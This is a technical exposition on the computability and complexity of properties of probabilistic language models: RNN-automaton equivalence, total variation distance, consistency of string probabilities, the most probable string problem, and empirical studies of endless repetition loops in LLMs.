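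Limiting the length of the strings makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take very long. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that deciding whether a network and an automaton agree on all strings of up to $m$ tokens is EXP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. This is because the input gives $m$ in binary, so a length of a million takes only 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the range of possible lengths. Deciding whether a machine halts within $m$ steps is EXP-complete when $m$ is written this way, and the halting network turns that question into one about agreement. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist, even though the alphabet has one token and so only $m+1$ strings need checking.

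The problem becomes decidable when only approximate agreement is required. Given a consistent network $R$, a consistent automaton $A$ and a number $c > 0$, an algorithm can decide whether any string $s$ has $|R(s) - A(s)| > c$. It checks the strings one by one and answers "yes" if it finds such a gap. It also adds up the probabilities each model assigns to the strings checked so far. Once both totals reach $1-c$, no remaining string can have a probability above $c$ in either model, so no remaining gap can exceed $c$, and the algorithm answers "no". The argument works for every computable activation function.

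If $c$ is one in a million, the algorithm needs at most the 20 shortest strings to compare Chen and colleagues' halting network with the coin, because their total probability exceeds $1-c$ in both models. The largest gap, $0.23 \cdot 2^{-T}$, exceeds $c$ only if the machine halts within 17 steps. Otherwise, the algorithm correctly returns "no", but this doesn't show whether the machine halts later. Deciding exact equivalence would require $c = 0$, and the algorithm could then stop only if the totals reached 1, which no finite number of strings achieves.

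Even approximate agreement is hard to check quickly. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the gap question is NP-hard when the strings have a bounded length. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy $k$ clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false or $x_5$ is true". A string of $n$ bits represents one assignment. The automaton picks a clause at random, writes random bits, and keeps track of whether they satisfy the clause. After $n$ bits, it is more likely to stop if the clause is satisfied.

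The network in this proof has no memory. With one choice of parameters, it gives the bits 0 and 1 a probability of 0.4 each and the end marker 0.2 at every step. If an assignment satisfies a fraction $f$ of the clauses, the automaton gives its string $1+3f$ times the probability that the network does. The gap is largest when $f = 1$, so a suitable $c$ separates satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Because the network is so simple, the result also holds for LSTMs and GRUs, two more elaborate recurrent designs, and for networks with only a few bits of precision. The problem is therefore still hard at fixed precision, even though it becomes decidable.

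### Distance between hidden Markov models

A pair of models can have tiny gaps on individual strings and still differ greatly overall, if the gaps are numerous. The total variation distance takes this into account. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of strings, which equals half the sum of all the gaps:

$$d(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \max_{W} |\pi_1(W) - \pi_2(W)| = \frac12 \sum_{s} |\pi_1(s) - \pi_2(s)|$$

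If this distance is at most 0.01 and one model writes texts in some forbidden set with probability 0.02, the other does so with probability at most 0.03.

Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, studied the total variation distance between models that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move until they stop. Each such model is a generating probabilistic automaton, so the linear-algebra algorithm can decide whether the distance is 0. Kiefer proved that no algorithm can decide whether the distance exceeds a given threshold.

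The proof starts from an accepting probabilistic automaton with $k$ tokens and the undecidable question of whether it accepts some word with probability above 1/2. From this automaton Kiefer builds two models. At each step, both continue with probability 1/2, choosing one of the $k$ tokens at random, and otherwise write one of the special tokens $b$, $f_+$ and $f_-$ and stop. The first model chooses between $b$ and $f_+$ by tossing a fair coin. The second runs the automaton on the word it is writing, and ends with $f_+$ if the automaton is in an accepting state and with $f_-$ if it is not. For a word $w$ that the automaton accepts with probability $p(w)$,

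$$\pi_1(wf_+) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2k}\right)^{|w|} \cdot \tfrac14, \qquad \pi_2(wf_+) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2k}\right)^{|w|} \cdot \tfrac{p(w)}{2}.$$

The second probability is larger exactly when $p(w) > 1/2$. If $p(w) \le 1/2$ for every word $w$, the first model gives every string ending in $b$ or $f_+$ at least as much probability as the second does. The distance is then the difference between the total probabilities of these strings in the two models, which is easy to compute. If $p(w) > 1/2$ for even one word, the distance is larger than this difference. Deciding whether the distance exceeds this difference is therefore equivalent to deciding whether some word has $p(w) > 1/2$.

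An algorithm can nevertheless approximate the distance to any accuracy. Sufficiently accurate approximations settle whether the distance is above the threshold unless the two are equal, which happens in Kiefer's construction whenever no word passes 1/2. Approximating the distance is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of problems such as 3-SAT, but it requires only a polynomial amount of memory. Kiefer left open whether an algorithm can decide if the distance is at least the threshold, as opposed to strictly above it.

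Much of the difficulty in computing the total variation distance between hidden Markov models comes from the absolute values in the sum. If we square each difference in probability instead, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the sum exactly, because squaring a difference doesn't require knowing which model gave the string more probability. For recurrent networks, the halting network shows that no algorithm can decide even whether the total variation distance exceeds 0, the one threshold that is easy for hidden Markov models.

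### How automaton extraction tests agreement

Researchers who want an automaton that imitates a network have to replace the exact equivalence test with something weaker. In their 2021 talk, Marzouk and de la Higuera say such an automaton is worth having because it is smaller, easier to check for unwanted properties, and useful to someone trying to steal a model. Their 2020 survey describes methods from the 1990s that grouped a network's hidden states into clusters and treated each cluster as one state. Many later methods adapt Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, in which a learner asks a teacher what the target does on a given string and whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the target. Running the network answers the first question. For the second, according to the survey, Weiss and colleagues compared samples from both models and proved a guarantee for a relaxed notion of equivalence.

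*PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) presents a learner that queries a network only for the probabilities of whole strings. It stores these probabilities in a tree that branches at every token and uses them to estimate the next-token probabilities at each node. It then merges nodes as long as the merged model's probability for every string seen so far stays within a tolerance $\mu$ of the network's. When the merged nodes form a complete automaton, the learner queries whether the automaton agrees with the network to within $\mu$ on every string. If it receives a counterexample, it adds more branches to the tree.

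When nodes are merged by tolerance, closeness does not divide them into clean classes, unlike equality, because one node can be within the tolerance of two others that are not within the tolerance of each other. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) studies the algebra of both kinds of relation as a common foundation for extraction algorithms.

Baumgartner and Verwer tested their learner on ten trained networks from a public competition, with alphabets of 7 to 66 tokens. They set $\mu$ to 0.0001. For the equivalence test, they tried 10,000 random strings and accepted the automaton if none was a counterexample. On a laptop, nine of the ten runs took 3 to 30 minutes, and the tenth took 106 minutes. Their automata had 10 to 91 states. The competition winners' automata had 55 to 1,412 states and smaller errors on all ten networks.

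If every string in the evaluation had been within the tolerance, the mean squared error would have been at most $0.0001^2$, or $10^{-8}$. It was larger for eight of the ten networks, which suggests that the random test accepted automata that broke the tolerance on other strings. This is unsurprising, because few strings can be counterexamples. A model can give a probability above 0.0001 to fewer than 10,000 strings, and if both models give a string a probability below 0.0001, the difference cannot exceed the tolerance. At most 20,000 strings can therefore be counterexamples, whereas an alphabet of 20 tokens has 64 million strings of length six alone. Unless the generator favours likely strings, almost any automaton would pass most of its tests.

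Sampling the strings from the network itself concentrates the test on likely strings and allows a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. If 10,000 independent samples show no disagreement, one can say with 95% confidence that a further sample would show one with a probability of at most about 0.0003. This guarantee doesn't rule out disagreement on rare strings. Suppose the machine inside the halting network halts at step 30. The network then differs from the coin only on strings of at least 30 tokens, and the chance that 10,000 samples include even one of these is about 1 in 107,000.

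## Whether the probabilities of all finite strings add up to one

A language model loses probability to endless text when its termination probability falls too fast. Consider a model with a single token $a$, and let $q_t$ be its termination probability at step $t$. The text is still running after step $n$ if the model has failed to stop at every step so far, which has probability

$$(1-q_0)(1-q_1)\cdots(1-q_n).$$

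If this product shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, the model is consistent. If it converges to a positive number, that number is the probability of writing $a$ forever, and the probabilities of the finite strings add up to one minus that number.

Suppose first that $q_t = 1/(t+2)$, so that the model stops with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. Neighbouring factors cancel:

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n+1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

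This tends to 0, so the model loses nothing, even though its termination probability also tends to 0. Now suppose that $q_t = 1/(t+2)^2$. The factors cancel again, but something remains:

$$\frac{1\cdot 3}{2\cdot 2}\cdot\frac{2\cdot 4}{3\cdot 3}\cdots\frac{(n+1)(n+3)}{(n+2)(n+2)} = \frac{n+3}{2(n+2)}$$

This tends to 1/2, so the model loses exactly half of its probability.

Du and colleagues give the general rule that, if every $q_t$ is less than 1, the product tends to 0 exactly when the sum $q_0+q_1+q_2+\dots$ is infinite. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.645. Their paper also describes a one-neuron network whose $q_t$ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. Its activation function is softplus, which maps $x$ to $\log(1+e^x)$, so its state grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

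Consistent models can still generate very long texts. In the first example, a text has at least $k$ tokens with probability $1/(k+1)$. One text in a thousand therefore reaches 999 tokens, and the average length is infinite.

With several tokens, the termination probability depends on what the model has written. The exact condition of Du and colleagues therefore uses the average termination probability over all texts still running at step $t$, weighted by their prefix probabilities. A model is consistent if and only if these averages have an infinite sum or one of them equals 1. Computing them is usually impractical because the number of texts grows exponentially with $t$. A simpler test is often enough. A model is consistent if the termination probability is at least $f(t)$ after every text of length $t$ and the sum of the $f(t)$ is infinite.

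One of their examples shows how a model can lose probability without any gradual decline. Every text begins with $a$. After an $a$, the model writes another $a$ with probability 0.7, writes a $b$ with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a $b$, it can only write more $b$'s. The finite strings therefore have a total probability of 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3. Consistency is easy to check for finite automata like this one, because it only requires that the automaton can reach a stop from every reachable state. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues call all probabilistic finite-state automata consistent if no transition leaves a final state, but consistency also requires that there are no traps like the $b$ in this example.

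### A network that stops only if a machine halts

For recurrent networks with ReLU, no such check exists. To prove this, Chen and colleagues start from the network that simulates a Turing machine $M$ and add three neurons. With $g_t$ for the halting signal at step $t$, the new neurons follow these rules, all starting from 0:

$$\begin{aligned} h_t(1) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\left(h_{t-1}(1) + g_{t-1}\right) \\ h_t(2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\left(h_{t-1}(2) + 1\right) \\ h_t(3) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\left(h_{t-1}(3) + 3h_{t-1}(1)\right) \end{aligned}$$

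The first neuron is a latch that is 0 until the signal arrives and 1 from then on. The second is a counter with the value $t+1$. The third stays at 0 while the latch is 0 and then rises by 3 at every step. The logit of $a$ equals the counter, and the end marker's logit equals the third neuron minus the counter.

If $M$ never halts, the third neuron remains at 0. The two logits are $t+1$ and $-(t+1)$, and the termination probability is

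$$q_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{2(t+1)}},$$

which is about 0.119 at the start, then 0.018, 0.0025 and 0.0003. These values have a finite sum, so the network is inconsistent. All finite strings together have a probability of about 0.138, and with the remaining 0.862 the network writes $a$ forever.

If $M$ halts after $T$ steps, the third neuron overtakes the counter. From step $T+1$ on, the end marker's logit minus the logit of $a$ is $t-3T-5$, which increases by 1 at every step. The termination probability reaches 1/2 at step $3T+5$ and then approaches 1, so the text ends with probability 1 and the network is consistent.

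For a machine that halts after 10 steps, the termination probability falls to about 4 in 100 billion at step 11. It then grows by a factor of about $e$ per step until it nears 1/2, which it reaches at step 35. For a machine that halts after a million steps, most texts have about three million tokens.

The network is thus consistent if and only if $M$ halts, so consistency is undecidable.

A rise of 2 per step in the third neuron would have been enough for this proof. The termination probability would then stay at $1/(1+e^{2T+4})$ once the machine had halted, and a positive constant summed over infinitely many steps is infinite. With a rise of 3, the same network also gives some string a fairly high probability if the machine halts, which Chen and colleagues use in their proof about the best string problem.

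No algorithm can approximate the total probability for every network, either. The total for Chen and colleagues' network is either 0.138 or 1, depending on whether the machine halts, so an algorithm that estimated every network's total to within 0.4 would solve the halting problem.

### Neither answer can always be confirmed

An algorithm can confirm that a network's total exceeds 0.9 or 0.99, whenever this is true, by adding up the probabilities of more and more strings. But this method can never confirm that the network is consistent, meaning that its total is 1, because no finite number of strings reaches that total.

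A small change to the network shows that no other method can do so in every case. The modified network keeps the latch, fixes the end marker's logit at 0, and uses as the logit of $a$ a counter that starts only once the latch is 1. If $M$ never halts, both logits stay at 0 and the network is the fair coin, which is consistent. If $M$ halts after $T$ steps, the network then behaves like the inconsistent one-neuron network of Du and colleagues, and loses about $0.298\cdot 2^{-(T+1)}$ of its probability. The modified network is therefore consistent exactly when $M$ runs forever, so a procedure that confirmed every consistent network would also confirm every machine that runs forever, which no procedure can do.

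No procedure can confirm every case of inconsistency either, because Chen and colleagues' network is inconsistent exactly when $M$ runs forever. Therefore, neither consistency nor inconsistency is semi-decidable. Equivalence is easier in this respect, because inequivalence is semi-decidable.

### Grammars have a test

The probabilities of all finite strings can also add up to less than one under a probabilistic context-free grammar, but an algorithm can detect when this happens. Such a grammar generates text by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules with fixed probabilities. Suppose a grammar starts with the symbol $S$ and replaces each $S$ by $SS$ with probability 0.6 and by the token $a$ with probability 0.4. The text is finished when no $S$ is left.

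Let $x$ be the probability that a single $S$ eventually turns into a finished text. Either it becomes $a$ at once, or it becomes two $S$'s, both of which must finish:

$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2$$

This equation has the solutions 1 and 2/3. We can tell which is correct from the probability of finishing within a given number of rounds, where each round replaces every $S$ present. This probability is 0 for no rounds, 0.4 for one, $0.4+0.6\cdot 0.4^2 = 0.496$ for two, and about 0.548 for three. It keeps rising but never passes 2/3, because putting a value of at most 2/3 into the right-hand side gives at most 2/3 again. The finite strings therefore have a total probability of 2/3. With the remaining probability of 1/3, the grammar produces new $S$'s faster than it removes them.

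This happens because each $S$ produces 2 · 0.6 = 1.2 new $S$'s on average. If the first rule had a probability of 1/2 or less, the average would be at most 1 and the grammar would be consistent. For a grammar with several symbols, the averages form a table showing how many symbols of each kind each symbol produces. If the grammar has no useless symbols, it is consistent when the table's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and inconsistent when it is above 1, while the case of exactly 1 needs further analysis. Chen and colleagues credit the necessary and sufficient conditions to Taylor Booth and Richard Thompson, who published them in 1973. The same process appears in models of population growth where each individual has a random number of offspring. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (2012) presents efficient algorithms for both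 these models and the grammars.

The test works because every $S$ behaves in the same way, whatever happened before, so one unknown per symbol is enough to describe the whole process. A recurrent network's termination probability can depend on everything the network has computed so far, and no fixed set of equations captures this dependence.

Standard training also keeps grammars consistent. To derive a string of $n$ $a$'s, the example grammar uses the first rule $n-1$ times and the second $n$ times. If training sets the rule probabilities to the frequencies in a finite collection of texts, the first rule always gets a probability below 1/2, so training cannot produce the inconsistent grammar above. Chen and colleagues cite a general theorem to this effect by Mark-Jan Nederhof and Giorgio Satta.

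### When consistency is automatic

Many networks are consistent because of their design. Suppose that a model has $V$ tokens besides the end marker, and that none of its logits ever leaves the range from $-B$ to $B$. Softmax then keeps the termination probability above a fixed minimum:

$$q_t \ge \frac{e^{-B}}{e^{-B}+Ve^{B}} = \frac{1}{1+Ve^{2B}} = \varepsilon > 0$$

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that if a recurrent model's hidden state stays within a fixed distance of zero, the probability that a text has not ended after $n$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon > 0$ is a lower bound on the probability of ending at each step. This bound tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to one.

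Networks that use tanh as their activation function meet this condition because tanh only returns values between −1 and 1. The value in an LSTM's memory cell can grow without limit, but the network applies tanh to it and multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 before passing it to the output layer. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, has the same effect when a model applies it to its last layer, even if the earlier layers use ReLU.

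Du and colleagues proved that every transformer with a fixed number of layers and a softmax output is also consistent. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the usual model families are consistent, except for recurrent networks with ReLU.

A recurrent model can be consistent even if its hidden state grows, provided that it grows slowly. Let $k$ be the largest distance between the end marker's output weights and those of any other token. Du and colleagues show that the model is consistent if $k$ times the length of its hidden state vector is eventually at most $\log t$. The termination probability is then at least $1/(1+Vt)$, and these bounds sum to infinity. The condition is not necessary, because the states of Chen and colleagues' network grow in proportion to $t$ and the network is still consistent if its machine halts.

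No algorithm can determine from the weights of a ReLU network whether its logits are bounded, so the bound has to come from the architecture. This follows from the modified network above, whose logits stay bounded exactly when $M$ never halts. The guarantees also require softmax, because a function such as sparsemax can give the end marker a probability of exactly 0 at every step.

The guarantee can be very weak in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and logits between −20 and 20, the minimum $\varepsilon$ is about 1 in $10^{22}$. Such a model is certain to stop eventually, but the bound allows it to generate text for longer than any computer could run.

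Users of language models normally impose a maximum length, which forces the total probability to be 1. The verifier *BEAVER* needs either such a limit or a consistent model, because it treats the probability of an unfinished response as the total probability of all its completions. In an inconsistent model, part of that probability can belong to texts that never end.

### The suggestion about LSTMs

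Every LSTM with a softmax output is consistent, so an algorithm that always answers "yes" correctly decides whether such an LSTM is consistent. Chen and colleagues were therefore wrong about consistency when they suggested at the end of their paper that the case would be the same for more complicated models such as LSTMs. Like their network, an LSTM can count, using its memory cell, but it cannot pass an unlimited count to the end marker's logit. In their 2021 talk, Marzouk and de la Higuera listed consistency as undecidable for networks with ReLU, but cited Welleck and colleagues for the fact that LSTMs and GRUs are always consistent.

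However, bounded logits do not make the other questions decidable. The proof that equivalence is undecidable uses only consistent networks whose logits are always 0 or 1. Whether it also applies to LSTMs with exact arithmetic depends on whether their smooth activation functions can simulate a Turing machine without error, which the bound on their outputs doesn't determine.

### Training on finite data

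A recurrent network, unlike a grammar, can remain inconsistent under training. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-layer network and a single training text, the string $a$. The first layer counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second layer subtracts 2 from the count and applies ReLU, which gives 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on. This value is the logit of $a$, and the end marker's logit is always 0.

To produce the training text, the network must write $a$ at step 0 and stop at step 1. Each has probability 1/2, so the text has probability 1/4. From step 1 onwards, the termination probabilities match those of Du and colleagues' inconsistent network, so this network writes $a$ forever with half the probability that theirs does, about 0.149.

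Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter according to its effect on the probability of the training text. Here all the effects are 0. Raising the output bias of $a$ would help at step 0 and do equal harm at step 1. The second layer's weights have no effect at step 0, because ReLU's input is −1 and a small change leaves its output at 0. At step 1 the input is exactly 0, where ReLU has no derivative, but training software normally uses 0. The parameters therefore never change. The training text also ends at step 1, so training doesn't penalise what the network does later.

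Chen and colleagues constructed this stationary point by hand, rather than training a network and finding that it had become inconsistent. Their argument doesn't show that training from an ordinary starting point would ever lead there. They left open whether a single-layer network can have the same problem.

### Endless text from consistent models

A consistent model can still generate text forever if the decoding method excludes some tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If a model gives $a$ a probability of 0.6 and the end marker 0.4 at every step, it is consistent, but greedy decoding produces $a$ forever. Top-$k$ sampling picks at random from the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-$p$ sampling, or nucleus sampling, picks at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$.

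Welleck and colleagues proved that all these methods can turn a consistent model into one that never stops. They constructed a tanh network that always ranks the end marker last, so any method that discards at least the lowest-ranked token never picks the end marker.

In 2020, they also measured how often this happens. They trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia text, gave them ten tokens to continue, and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. With greedy decoding, 12.35% of continuations from the tanh networks and 1.53% from the LSTMs reached the limit. The share was 0.01% or less with top-$k$ sampling and 0 with sampling from the full distribution. For a small version of GPT-2, an early transformer, 37.91% of continuations reached a lower limit of 500 tokens with greedy decoding.

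One of their remedies makes the model's termination probability rise at every step by multiplying the previous probability of continuing by a factor of at most $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the termination probability passes 1/2 within 693 steps, and greedy decoding must then pick the end marker. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the same remedy removed all the overlong GPT-2 continuations but made the model's predictions worse, raising its perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3.

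Most of the endless texts observed in newer models are loops that repeat the same passage. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, analyse when a model can leave such a loop. Under sampling from the full distribution, the model always has some chance of escape. The loop can last forever with positive probability only if the chances of escape at successive repetitions have a finite sum, which is the same criterion as for consistency. Under top-$p$ sampling with a threshold above 1/2, the model cannot leave the loop at any position where the loop's next token has a probability of at least $p$, because the program then discards every other token.

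Models tend to assign a passage higher probability the more often they have repeated it. Chen and Wang fed eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, passages repeated up to 200 times. With $p = 0.9$, between 71% and 100% of the passages ended in a loop without an exit, compared with none under full sampling. In ordinary generation at default settings, Llama-3.1-8B also looped in 7% of its responses to prompts for prose and 16% of those to prompts for structured text such as lists or data records.

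Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, loop particularly often at low temperature, a setting that makes sampling less random by favouring the most probable tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on problems from a mathematics contest in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times, so some of these responses may still have ended. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and a related one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. The researchers attribute the looping mainly to errors in what the models had learned, since models trained to imitate a larger one looped far more than the original.

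Endless responses are rare on some tasks when models run with the settings their developers recommend. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) collected 45,000 answers to mathematics problems from three models, allowing up to 65,536 tokens for each. Only 31 answers reached the limit, and 25 of these ended in exact repetition. Even so, one model's last 11 answers took up more than half of its running time. The share of endless responses can be much larger on harder tasks. In tests of *ExpConCAD* (2026), a system that turns descriptions of shapes into computer-aided designs, Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until its context window was full in 8.5% to 10% of samples, while GPT-5 did not do this.

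Some overlong responses contain no exact loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has a separate category for responses in which the model was still correcting itself when it ran out of tokens. We cannot tell from the experiments whether such a response would have ended a few tokens later or never. The experiments used three prompts that often triggered overlong responses in two models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. On one of these prompts, two smaller models ended normally in every run, so larger models do not always loop less.

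## Whether any string exceeds a given probability

The network that Chen and colleagues used to prove consistency undecidable also shows that the best string problem is undecidable. The network's termination probability depends on whether the simulated machine $M$ halts, and that difference changes the probability of its most probable string by a factor of more than two.

If $M$ never halts, the termination probability starts at $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.119, and falls at every step. Every string's probability includes one termination probability as a factor, so no string is more probable than the empty string, which has probability $1/(1+e^2)$.

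If $M$ halts after $T$ steps, the termination probability climbs back and reaches 1/2 at step $3T+5$. The string with that many tokens has the probability

$$R(a^{3T+5}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(t+1)}}\cdot\prod_{j=1}^{2T+4}\frac{1}{1+e^{-j}}\cdot\frac12$$

The first product is the chance that the text continues through every step up to the halt, and it is at least 0.862. The second product covers the steps after the halt, counted backwards from step $3T+5$, and is at least 0.595. The string's probability is therefore always above 0.25.

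For a machine that halts after two steps, the first product has the factors 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998, and the second has eight factors that rise from 0.731 to 0.9997. The string $a^{11}$ has a probability of about 0.257, and $a^{10}$ and $a^{12}$ have about 0.19 each. Chen and colleagues print the exponent as $3T-5$, which must be a slip, because for $T = 2$ it gives the string $a$, which has a probability of only 0.016.

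Some string thus has a probability above 0.12 if and only if $M$ halts, so the best string problem is undecidable.

No algorithm can estimate the highest probability for every network, even roughly. Suppose one always returned a number between half the highest probability and the highest probability itself. For this network, it would return less than 0.12 if $M$ never halts and more than 0.128 if $M$ halts, so it would solve the halting problem.

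A small change to the network, which Chen and colleagues do not consider, rules out much coarser estimates as well. Multiplying both logits by 10 and then adding 5 to the end marker's logit lowers the highest probability to about 3 in 10 million if $M$ never halts, and raises it to more than 0.98 if $M$ halts. Increasing the 10 and the 5 in the same proportion brings the two probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. Therefore, no algorithm can estimate the highest probability to within any fixed factor, and the best string problem is undecidable for every fixed $c$ between 0 and 1.

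### Consistent networks

In this proof, the network is inconsistent whenever $M$ runs forever. Chen and colleagues show that the question is decidable for networks known to be consistent. Like the algorithm for approximate agreement between a network and an automaton, theirs lists all strings and adds up their probabilities. It answers "yes" if it finds a string above $c$, and "no" once the total exceeds $1-c$. The total tends to 1, so the algorithm always stops.

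For the fair coin and $c = 0.6$, the algorithm needs to check only the empty string. That string has probability 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for all the others together, so no string can exceed 0.6. For the network above with a machine that never halts, the total probability of all strings never passes 0.138. With $c = 0.12$, the algorithm would run forever because the total would have to reach 0.88 for it to stop.

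The same reasoning can be used to find the most probable string, as the thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* does for a finite-state model. The search can stop once the probability not yet accounted for is smaller than that of the most probable string found so far. A string with a probability above 1/2 must be the most probable, so the search can stop as soon as it finds one.

No approximation can show that a string's probability $R(s)$ is exactly $c$, but a program can test this using algebra. If $m$ is a common denominator of the logits involved, $R(s)$ is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are polynomials in $e^{1/m}$ with integer coefficients. Since $e^{1/m}$ is transcendental, it is not a root of any such polynomial except the zero polynomial. $R(s)$ can therefore equal a rational $c$ only if the equation remains true when a variable $x$ replaces $e^{1/m}$, which the program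 can check.

### Extending only the likely prefixes

Listing every string is wasteful, because most strings can be ruled out early by an improbable prefix. Adding a token to a prefix cannot raise its probability, so if a string has a probability above $c$, each of its prefixes does too. A search can therefore start from the empty prefix and extend only prefixes whose probability is above $c$.

A text has at most one prefix of a given length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most 1. The number of prefixes with probability above $c$ is therefore less than $1/c$ at each length. With $c = 0.001$, the search follows at most 999 prefixes at each length, however large the vocabulary is.

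The search stops when it reaches a length at which no prefix has probability above $c$. If it never stops, the surviving prefixes form an infinite tree in which each prefix has finitely many one-symbol continuations, and such a tree always contains an endless path. Every prefix along this path has probability above $c$, so the model generates that endless text with probability at least $c$. This is impossible for a consistent model, which gives endless texts a total probability of 0.

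The search also stops for many inconsistent models. A model that writes random bits forever half the time loses half its probability to endless texts, but each of those texts has probability 0. Du and colleagues' one-neuron network, by contrast, writes $a$ forever with probability 0.298. With $c = 0.3$ the search stops at the prefix of six $a$'s, whose probability is 0.299, but with $c = 0.29$ it never stops. The best string problem is thus undecidable only because of networks that might put a substantial probability on one endless text.

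If the termination probability is always at least some known $\varepsilon > 0$, one can say in advance when the search will stop. A prefix of $n$ tokens then has a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which can exceed $c$ only if

$$n < \frac{\ln c}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.001$, the right-hand side is about 687.3, so no string of more than 687 tokens can exceed the threshold. At most 999 prefixes at each length from 0 to 687 have probability above $c$, which makes fewer than 700,000 in total. A tighter bound follows from the fact that the probabilities of all prefixes add up to the average number of steps the model takes, which is at most $1/\varepsilon = 100$. Fewer than 100/0.001, or 100,000, prefixes can therefore be above $c$, and each requires one update of the network. These estimates do not appear in Chen and colleagues' paper, but they follow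 from the two inequalities given here.

With the minimum of 1 in $10^{22}$ from the bounded-logits example, the formula allows strings of about $7\cdot 10^{22}$ tokens. The search may still stop after a few tokens, because it uses the model's actual probabilities rather than $\varepsilon$.

Colin de la Higuera and José Oncina published a search of this kind in 2013, before the theorems about networks, in *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine*. Chen and colleagues note in their preprint that such algorithms could be converted for recurrent networks if the solution's length were bounded, and that the result would resemble beam search. Beam search, the standard heuristic in machine translation, keeps a fixed number of the best prefixes at each length and drops the rest. The prefix search drops a prefix only when its probability is too low, so it never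 loses a string whose probability exceeds $c$. It also needs no length limit, provided that no endless text has a probability of $c$ or more.

The verifier *BEAVER* searches in a similar way but always extends the most probable prefix it has not yet extended. Wadhwa and colleagues, who built it, prove that this order is the best possible, because any verifier that has to resolve every string more probable than a given tolerance must extend every prefix above that tolerance, and this search extends exactly those. When the tolerance is positive, the search always stops on the models they tested, whose responses have a maximum length. On an inconsistent ReLU network it could run forever, although they write that it always stops.

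### Strings longer than any computable bound

For a consistent network, the enumeration always ends, but nobody can calculate from the network's size how long it may take. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of a network's size is an upper bound on the length of its most probable string.

Their proof uses the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. $BB(n)$ is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with $n$ states and two tape symbols that halts when started on an empty tape. Each number is finite, but no computable function exceeds $BB(n)$ for every $n$. With such a function, one could run any $n$-state machine for that many steps and conclude that it never halts if it had not halted by then. This would decide whether each machine halts on an empty tape, which no algorithm can do.

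The network that simulates a halting machine is consistent, and its most probable string has $3T+5$ tokens, more than the number of steps the machine takes. A computable bound on the length of most probable strings would therefore also bound the Busy Beaver numbers. This argument works for any computable translation of machines into networks, regardless of the exact number of neurons.

The value for five states is 47,176,870 steps. The most probable string of the network that simulates this machine is 141,530,615 tokens long, even though the machine's table has only ten entries.

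This does not conflict with the bound of 687 tokens, which depends on a known minimum termination probability. Each of these consistent networks has a minimum, but it is roughly $e^{-(2T+4)}$ for a machine that halts after $T$ steps, so finding it requires finding $T$.

### Why short strings can still be hard to find

Chen and colleagues prove that the best string problem is NP-complete for consistent networks and strings of polynomial length. It belongs to NP because running the network once on a given string is a quick way to check that its probability exceeds $c$. It is also at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm would exist only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

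The preprint and the published version prove this in different ways. The preprint by Chen and colleagues starts from 0-1 integer programming. An instance has $n$ variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and $k$ constraints of the form

$$A_{i1}x_1 + A_{i2}x_2 + \dots + A_{in}x_n \le B_i$$

with whole numbers $A_{ij}$ and $B_i$. The task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies all the constraints.

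The network reads an assignment as a string of bits and stores each bit in its own neuron. While it reads, it gives the end marker a tiny probability $\delta$ and divides the rest equally between 0 and 1. It then tests each constraint with two neurons. If $L_i$ is the left-hand side of constraint $i$, the difference

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + B_i - L_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(B_i - L_i)$$

is 1 if the constraint holds and 0 if it does not, because all the numbers are whole. The sum of these differences is $d$, the number of satisfied constraints. For one step, the network then sets the termination probability to $(d+1)/(k+2)$, and afterwards it returns to $\delta$.

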